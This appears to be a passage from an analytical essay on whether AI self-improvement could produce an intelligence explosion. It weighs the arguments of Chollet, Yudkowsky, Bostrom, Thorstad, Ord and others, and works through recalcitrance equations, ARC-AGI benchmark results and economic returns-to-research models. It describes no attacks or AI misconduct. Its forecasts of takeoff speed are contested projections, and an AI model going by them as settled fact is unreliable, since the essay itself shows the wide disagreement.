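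Chollet argues that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together, and is not a property of the brain alone in the way that height is a property of a building. He also argues that every known example of intelligence is specialized. An octopus's intelligence is suited to living as an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. In support he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

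He then argues that people are not limited by their brains. Children who grow up outside human culture do not acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a vocabulary of perhaps 5,000 words. Most people with exceptional IQs solve no great problem, and Einstein might have remained a patent clerk without the right problem at the right time. The intelligence that has grown over those 10,000 years is stored outside people's heads, in books, computers and institutions. Chollet thinks no individual can build superhuman AI, but civilization will. He expects that no individual AI will be able to build an AI superior to itself either.

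Chollet finally argues that science is already a recursively self-improving system. It produces better instruments and computers, which make further science easier, yet he sees no explosion. The number of researchers and papers grows exponentially, but the output, measured by the significance of discoveries, grows about linearly. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate discoveries from different periods and found that the ratings stayed flat. Chollet attributes this to bottlenecks, since whenever one part of a system improves, another part limits the whole. Programmers often see this when they make one routine ten times faster and the whole program barely speeds up, because it now spends its time waiting for the disk.

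### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky's most technical reply concerns the no free lunch theorem. It averages over all possible problems, and in nearly all of those the data have no pattern to learn. He illustrates this with a coin whose bias nobody knows. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule associated with Laplace gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always gives 73% does slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias, until Laplace's rule catches up after a couple of hundred flips, but it does terribly on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general than either rule. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on 1/3 for heads, while a person notices the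 pattern and then predicts every flip.

No learning method would beat guessing in a universe of pure noise, but ours has regularities, so some learners are more general than others. In Yudkowsky's version of the octopus example, people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't. He accepts that any learner needs some experience of a new problem, but says Chollet gave no reason to think it needs much.

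Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument would not rule out human beings. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies, their surroundings and one another, and even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. Yet humans surpassed them without needing an environment prepared by advanced chimpanzees. For the same reason, Yudkowsky gives little weight to the limits of human geniuses. John von Neumann's brain had the same basic design as other people's, he argues, so we can learn little from his career about what a brain a hundred times the size could do. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human players after playing against itself for three days.

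AlphaGo Zero is the weaker example because Go has exact rules, so a computer can easily simulate the entire environment and play millions of games in it. Chollet conceded in the podcast that something like an explosion is probably possible within one specific field. The chimpanzee comparison covers intelligence in general, but biology explains only part of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems using things such as technological artifacts. A modern engineer's brain is much like that of a hunter 10,000 years ago, and nearly all the difference in what they can do comes from techne.

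Yudkowsky replies that humanity built up its knowledge without help from anyone more advanced, so a machine could too. This took people many thousands of years, but a machine might be much faster unless it has to wait for experiments. A language model also starts with some of the intelligence that Chollet locates in books, because it has trained on a large part of what people have written before anyone gives it a task. Chollet's comparison of a superhuman AI to a clever person raised in the jungle therefore fits it less well.

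In response to Chollet's claim that progress is linear, Yudkowsky pointed out that world GDP has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. GDP does not measure discovery, though, and he broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady rate. He attributed this to human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to find inside a single machine. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with only computers to experiment on, progress might be fifty times faster, a figure that already allows for large losses to bottlenecks. He said at the outset that he was judging Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an explosion would happen.

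### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found *Wired*, rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) criticizes Bostrom for drawing intelligence as one line that runs from small animals to geniuses and beyond. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus along such a line. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but thinks "no one entity will do all we do better". He relies on the engineering maxim that a designer cannot optimize every dimension at once, so a general-purpose machine performs worse than specialized ones.

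Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so it can apply even if intelligence has many dimensions. A system could satisfy it by outperforming humans on each of a thousand separate scales. Kelly's objection therefore depends on trade-offs between dimensions, and these are strictest when resources are fixed. With a given engine, a van goes more slowly when it carries more, but a larger engine can increase both load and speed.

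Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't be close to the maximum. Some tasks do have a maximum, and Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which programmers have solved completely, so no greater intelligence could play it better. He adds that the limits on intelligence in general may be too far away to matter. Neither man has evidence about where those limits are.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, accepts that human-level AI is possible in principle. But Brooks (2017) warns against inferring broad competence from performance on one task. If a person says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners reasonably assume the person knows a Frisbee's shape, whether one can eat it, and whether a three-month-old can play. Image-labelling systems in 2017 produced the same caption but could answer none of those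 questions. Brooks also objects to words such as "learn" and "understand", which cover many different abilities in people and only a small part of them in machines.

Current chatbots answer the Frisbee questions easily. Brooks also claimed that no program could follow a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, which is no longer true. His warning has held up better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, yet says that people who think GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". He argues that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Bostrom made much the same complaint about the recruit who is always on the first day of the job. A test result that would show that a person is ready for a role therefore doesn't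 show that a model is.

### One score for many tests

The psychologist Steven Pinker repeated the objection in a 2026 exchange of open letters. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In October, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point they will surpass people. He granted that the improvement will level off eventually, but saw no reason to expect that to happen just below human level.

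Alexander compares Pinker's position to a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which "proved" that no machine could be larger than a person because size has several dimensions. It is hard to say whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

This is an extrapolation, and it has worked over several generations of models. In 2022 critics pointed out that GPT-3 failed at adding one trophy to two, and GPT-4 later did it. The trend is less regular from one release to the next. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT 6.2 Astra had the intelligence but was worse in many practical respects, and he continued to work mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. Alexander's argument also does not establish how fast models will improve or how far they will surpass people, and Bostrom's conclusion depends on both.

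Measurement can at least test whether machine abilities rise together. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, builds on a similar idea. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and predicts the model's score as

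1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

If the slope is 1 and a benchmark has difficulty 2, a model with capability 2 should score 50% and a model with capability 4 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark of difficulty 5, the same two models should score about 5% and 27%. Epoch's software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the recorded scores at once. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even when the tests that challenged the old model are too easy for the new one.

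A good fit means that a model's scores on some tests predict its scores on others, which counts against the idea that machine skills vary independently. It doesn't establish a single underlying ability, because the formula gives each model only one number, even if there are several abilities. Larger models with more training data also tend to improve at everything, so size and data could make the scores on separate abilities rise together. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed all increase between the ages of 4 and 14, and one factor would fit all three even though they are different traits.

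Epoch's index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more intelligent. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, which is mostly tasks that are quick to set and easy to mark, and months of learning on the job are hard to test that way.

Bostrom's argument requires the abilities that matter most, including skill at AI research, to keep rising. It is easier to defend if these abilities rise together, but it does not require intelligence to be a single underlying ability.

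According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has suggested a different single measure, the perplexity of its models after the first stage of training, before they are trained with rewards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 0.6 would have a perplexity of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Lower is better, but perplexity cannot fall below 1, and it is not enough alone to determine which tasks a model can do.

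### Chollet's own tests

Chollet later proposed his own measure of intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this with puzzles that a system cannot have memorized. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC Prize, the non-profit he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, leading models scored below 10%. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%.

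A modest score on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 need not reflect broad ability. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a small program they wrote that searches for rules and has no neural network. It cost $0.000035 per puzzle and scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, about as well as the three best 2025 contest entries did on the private ones.

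ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment, and the score rewards using few actions. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* recorded that models did very badly at first. Six months after the release, one of them nearly completed the test.

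| Model | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Official score | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official score | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official score | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, reasoning effort set to none | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort | 99.9% |

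A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing it the state of the game and returning its moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work.

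OpenAI had already drawn attention to the effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so poorly on simple games. With reasoning retained, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

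Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and that TNW itself had published the comparison without saying so. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a large increase. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and was about 3.7 times as fast. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but it is advertising a product.

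These results partly support Chollet's view that performance depends on the whole system. The same model weights scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around them, which made more difference than the amount of reasoning. But the system was missing a memory of the model's own work, which engineers supplied by changing settings. Chollet's argument depends on lasting bottlenecks, and one like this slows progress for only weeks or months.

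The results count more heavily against the claim that machines are always narrow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, written in its own shorthand. A machine had overtaken the typical human player on the measure Chollet chose, which was how efficiently it learns an unfamiliar task.

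ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI. Its reason, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the open-ended world. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, still called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by the symbolic rules and called their robustness the key question. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

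Chollet's 2017 essay and his remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" may not reflect what he thinks now. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) republished the remark in October, but he made it on a podcast in 2024, before any of these results. The results also don't test his claim that self-improving systems advance only linearly, because ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a finished model learns a game and involves no model improving another.

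## How self-improvement would speed up or slow down

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depends on how quickly successive systems become more intelligent once machines do part of the work of improving them. In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* he expresses this speed as a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for each further unit of intelligence. If a team doubles its effort but each gain also takes twice as much, progress continues at the same pace. People supply all the effort at first, but the system begins to contribute as it becomes more capable. The crossover point is when it contributes more than everyone else combined.

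### Bostrom's worked cases

If recalcitrance stays constant after the crossover, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, because the system's effort grows along with its intelligence. Bostrom's more dramatic case starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose that a constant outside effort *c* has been doubling a system's capability every 18 months, a figure that also allows for better software. Constant effort and a constant doubling time together imply that recalcitrance has been falling as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. Now let the system add an effort equal to *I*:

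d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) ÷ (1/*I*) = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The 18-month doubling time fixes *c* at ln 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.0385 a month. The crossover comes when *I* equals *c*, and from there the system reaches any higher level *I* after

*t* = (1/*c*) × ln[2*I* / (*I* + *c*)] months.

The formula gives 7.5 months for the first doubling. As *I* grows without limit, the quantity in square brackets approaches 2, so the model reaches infinite intelligence 18 months after the crossover. The philosopher David Thorstad cites these figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to show how strong Bostrom's growth assumption is. Bostrom's arithmetic is sound apart from minor rounding. He puts a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months, but the exact answer is nearer 17.97, less than a day before intelligence becomes infinite in the model.

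Nearly all of this speed comes from falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant from the crossover onward, the system would start improving at the same speed, but a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take about 13 and a half years. If recalcitrance instead rose in proportion to intelligence from that point, the same increase would take more than 2,000 years.

Katja Grace, an AI forecaster who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, questioned the crossover point. The equation gives some support for her doubt, since nothing in it changes abruptly there. As the system's share of the work rises from 49% to 51%, the total effort rises by about 4%. In the version where recalcitrance rises with intelligence, the system slows down after the crossover, eventually to half its speed at that point. So even a reliable report that AI does most AI research would not establish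 that an explosion had begun.

### One exponent

A simpler example leaves outside effort aside. Let the effort equal *I* and let recalcitrance equal *I* raised to some power *q*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I* ÷ *I*^*q* = *I*^(1 − *q*).

If *I* starts at 1, the solution is *I* = (1 + *qt*)^(1/*q*), or *e*^*t* if *q* is zero. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| *q* | Cost of each further unit of intelligence | *I* at *t* = 1 | *I* at *t* = 4 |
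|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises with the square of *I* | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 | Rises in proportion to *I* | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Rises with the square root of *I* | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0 | Stays constant | 2.7 | 55 |
| −0.5 | Falls with the square root of *I* | 4 | Infinite since *t* = 2 |
| −1 | Falls in proportion to *I* | Infinite | Infinite since *t* = 1 |

The dispute about the speed of takeoff is largely about *q*. The two sides sometimes misunderstand each other because "accelerating" has two meanings. With *q* at 0.5, the system gains more in each unit of time than in the one before, yet its percentage growth keeps falling. Thorstad therefore separates absolute growth from relative growth. He also points out that exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years, it takes 20 years.

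No one expects a real machine to become infinitely intelligent. If the model predicts infinite intelligence, it must stop fitting at some earlier time. People who believe in the explosion claim only that it fits over a wide range of abilities before then.

### Why each gain might cost more than the last

Engineers often expect further improvements to take more effort because they have seen this happen. Someone tuning a slow program may halve its running time in an afternoon by removing one inefficient loop, then spend a month halving it again. Steve Newman, who posts as snewman, is a software engineer best known for Writely, the program that became Google Docs. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he doubts that self-improvement must keep accelerating once AI approaches human ability, because further improvement will probably require more effort too.

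But the engineer in the tuning example does not become more skilled over the month, whereas in Bostrom's loop the engineer improves along with the program. Percentage growth in that loop slows only if the effort needed for the next doubling rises faster than the engineer's ability, and ordinary experience with software gives little idea of whether it would.

A post on the singularity from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, bases its doubt on computational complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. In chess, large increases in computing power bring ever smaller improvements in play. If machine design is similar, and progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then a system at level 1,000,000 improves only twice as fast as one at level 1,000, and its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The post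 considers this very plausible but concedes that nobody knows whether designing machines resembles chess in this way.

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to show that recalcitrance must be high for one skill that any intelligent system needs, the ability to predict. He imagined a predictor that assigns a starting probability to each hypothesis, called a prior, and then revises the probabilities as data arrive. It could improve in four ways:

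- It could calculate the revisions more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It could calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior. Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is by definition whatever the predictor believed before it saw any data.
- It could obtain better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

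Benthall concluded that a system could not set off an explosion by rewriting its own algorithms. He also showed that if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, growth becomes linear too, which is the *q* = 1 row of the table. He thought Bostrom had overlooked the possibility of rising recalcitrance, but Bostrom conceded that computer emulations of human brains might soon meet diminishing returns.

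The limits Benthall describes are real, but they slow a system only when it gets near them, and he did not estimate how far away any of them are. His point about the prior also fits machine learning only loosely, because engineers improve something very like a network's prior whenever they test several designs and keep the one that learns best. Data is a more serious constraint, though the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that in games and formal mathematics a machine can generate and check unlimited training data without waiting for people or the physical world.

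*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems in which a language model revises its own answers, prompts or supporting code, and finds that most of these loops soon level off. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The review compares this with John von Neumann's suggestion that machines below some critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while machines above it could build more complex ones. But most of the reviewed programs don't change how the model is trained. A developer who uses a model to help build its successor can change far more, so these plateaus are weak evidence about whether that process would also level off.

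### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad makes the most complete case against explosive growth. He first argues that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth needs strong evidence, because such periods are rare. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to past growth, implied an infinite population by 2026. The world now has just over 8 billion people, and forecasters expect the number to level off this century.

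Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad doesn't expect machine researchers to escape this, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

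Bottlenecks, which Chollet also stressed, and physical constraints are two further reasons self-improvement might slow down. If engineers cannot speed up one tenth of a computation, the whole can run at most ten times faster. Chip makers face overheating, factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors not much larger than atoms.

His fifth reason is that performance rises far more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves like this, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

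Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once engineers had emulated one human brain on a computer, they could quickly make the emulation more efficient. A system that had read little could read the Library of Congress. Developers could buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all this might happen but sees no reason to think the gains would be large enough, or last long enough, to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that finding a single missing insight might be enough, or that a system's general reasoning might become good enough for it to take over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the conclusion.

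Training language models has since been a rough test of the library example. The models improved over several years and at growing expense, which fits Thorstad's expectation better than it fits a sudden leap, though the gains were larger than many sceptics had predicted.

### Moore's law and the choice of units

Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's use of history, because the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that each doubling of chip density took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

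Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed per unit of progress, so how it has changed depends on what counts as a unit. At a doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold over those 43 years. The research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold, but later doublings added far more transistors, so the research needed for each additional transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If the units are transistors, these figures imply a *q* of about −0.8, where Bostrom assumed −1. A system that improved itself with that *q* would still undergo an intelligence explosion, only a little later.

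Thorstad's doubt about performance weakens Bostrom's case more. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-millionfold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, each equal gain in intelligence takes twice as much hardware as the last, and *q* is positive.

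But whether a gain counts as "a fixed amount" also depends on the scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its expected odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions fit the same games, and no experiment could show that one of them is the true measure of skill. Bostrom's scale of intelligence has no units, so we can't use his equation to tell whether improvement would speed up or slow down without first choosing what to measure.

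### Chalmers and Yudkowsky

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 73 generations the newest system is a thousand times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers thought a 10% increase would more likely lead to a gain well above 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he pointed to the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing important.

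Thorstad answers that Turing worked when the easy discoveries in computing were still available, so his success is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent than he was but never designed a computer. Both points seem right. One comparison from the 1930s cannot support a claim about every level of intelligence. Chalmers's thesis is better read as a statement of what an explosion would require.

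Yudkowsky gave a fuller reply in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). He asked how large a further gain each gain in intelligence makes possible. He has compared the process to a chain reaction in uranium, which dies out if each splitting atom causes fewer than one further split on average and grows rapidly if it causes more. His evidence came mostly from outside computing. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although large brains use a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous. He argued that evolution would not have kept favouring larger brains if the benefits had been falling off steeply.

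This is suggestive, but evolution selected for whatever helped people leave descendants, which may have been skill at gossip or hunting more than the ability to design a better brain.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns Moore's law, which engineers achieved with brains that ran at the same speed throughout. He asked what would have happened if the engineers had been programs running on the chips they designed. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next would take 12 and the one after that 6, and infinitely many would fit into 48 months. Bloom's eighteen-fold increase works out at about 14% more research for each successive doubling, which raises the total only to 56 months. The thought experiment shows that ideas can become harder to find while the loop still accelerates, but it ignores the time it takes to build factories and test chips, which running faster would not shorten.

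The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one system would improve itself so fast independently of the rest of the economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his years of arguments with Yudkowsky about this. A similar debate followed Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter pointed out that standard growth models can produce accelerating growth despite strong diminishing returns if AI can do most economic work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Another thought the argument from bottlenecks proved too much, since bottlenecks had not stopped machines from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. A third replied that even explosive economic growth would not show that AI could overpower people.

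### The economists' version

Economists get round the problem of units by measuring software efficiency, *A*, the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing power can do. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the same model. The model they use comes from research on growth in general:

growth rate of *A* = constant × (research input)^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent β accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find as *A* grows. If β is 1, the same team's percentage rate of progress halves each time *A* doubles.

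The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency, *A*, doubles for each doubling of research input. Suppose research input doubles every year. *A* can grow at a steady rate only if the added input exactly offsets the added difficulty, which happens when *A* doubles λ/β times a year.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. The *q* in the earlier example equals β − λ. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

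| β | *r* | Effect of each doubling of *A* on its growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Halves it | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 | None | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | Raises it by 41% | About 40 months |

An *r* below 1 rules out a software explosion on fixed chips, but the feedback still increases the gains from adding chips. When a company doubles its chips, it can run twice as many AI researchers, so *A* eventually doubles *r* times. The more efficient software supplies more research, which adds *r*² doublings, and so on, for a total of *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, each doubling of chips leads to one doubling of efficiency, compared with half a doubling without the feedback. With *r* at 0.9, it leads to nine. A loop slightly below the threshold could therefore transform the technology for as long as companies kept adding chips.

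In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns against reading too much into such models. They describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but a million copies of a mediocre researcher are not equivalent to a brilliant one, so the models leave out the rise in intelligence that Good and Bostrom had in mind. Ord suggests treating them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

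Ord's main concern is how long one round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but each AI has to build its successor before the successor can start work. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Tripling capability each round would then give an 81-fold increase a year, but the curve would never become vertical, however large the gain from each round. For it to become vertical, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero length. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. He expects any period of such growth to end when nobody can shorten the rounds further.

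The threshold at *r* = 1 also applies to software alone. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two other loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. A software loop too weak to sustain itself might become self-sustaining when combined with these, although factories and power stations take years to build.

### Estimates of *r*

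To estimate *r*, a researcher needs to know how fast software efficiency has grown and how fast research input has grown over the same period. Research input is hard to define. Suppose efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months. Then *r* appears to be 1.5, and full automation leads to an explosion. But researchers also use computers for experiments. If spending on staff and computers together doubles every eight months, the same progress gives an *r* of 0.67, and there is no explosion. These figures are invented, but the difficulty affects every real estimate, and the answer depends on how much the supply of computing limits research.

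Newman summarized an early model by Tom Davidson in a comment on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. In that model, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks took a median of 2.9 years to reach 100%, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Newman found this mostly compatible with his own view but expected less from self-improvement. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, working for Forethought, used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They based it on fields such as computer vision, where researchers can compare gains in efficiency with the effort behind them. The range includes values at which self-improvement would die out and values at which it would keep accelerating, so the middle value gives only weak support for an explosion.

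The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in 2026. They found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress required more resources than the last, and their model suggested that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because β is above zero whenever ideas get harder to find, while an explosion fails only if β is also larger than λ.

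Much therefore depends on λ, which researchers have mostly had to assume. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Naam examined the assumptions behind such forecasts in a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* According to Naam, in an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which makes λ equal to 1. Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, assumed that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of nearly 1.4, although the growth model Ord describes limits λ to 1. If β were 1.2, growth would speed up under Chan's assumption but slow down under Eth and Davidson's.

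Naam thinks both assumptions are too generous. In the experiments he reviewed, adding AI agents to a hard problem brought gains that were logarithmic at best. If research as a whole worked that way, going from a thousand AI researchers to a million would only double the rate of progress, whereas a λ of 1 would multiply it by a thousand. Naam would like more data, and his evidence mostly concerns many agents working on the same problem. AI research also includes many separate experiments, and Naam says independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents. However, those experiments might not all get enough computing time.

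Naam's best-known claim, from the first essay, is that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He calls the calibration tentative and says he could be wrong, as forecasters who underestimated AI have been before. If his measure of strength is close to *r*, then *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the progress that outside investment produces. That estimate of *r* is far below Forethought's middle value for the same technology, and below even the bottom of its range. Naam expects AI research to be fully automated eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

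Dwarkesh Patel moved in the other direction during the same months. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and that automation would then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He relies partly on signs that AI is already speeding up work at the leading companies, including METR's findings at Anthropic. He also compares AI research with mathematics, where AI systems that keep working at a problem have recently found many results that people had missed.

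Patel's comparison suggests that β may not be constant. If human researchers have left many fairly easy ideas untouched, β would be low while AI worked through them and would rise afterwards. The loop could then exceed the threshold for a time before dropping below it again, and the size of the jump would depend on how many such ideas there are. Estimates of *r* from past research do not measure that number, because they reflect only the ideas people found.

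## Compute, experiments and the physical world as limits

Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, however quickly they thought of it. People who build these systems spend much of their time waiting for chips to become free, for a run to finish, or for a customer to report what broke. Many of them therefore doubt that faster thinking alone would bring an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected a project to multiply its computing power quickly by buying or renting more machines, which is easiest for a small project. The leading AI companies are no longer small, so the likelihood of an explosion now depends heavily on what they could achieve with the chips they already have.

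### One cycle of model development

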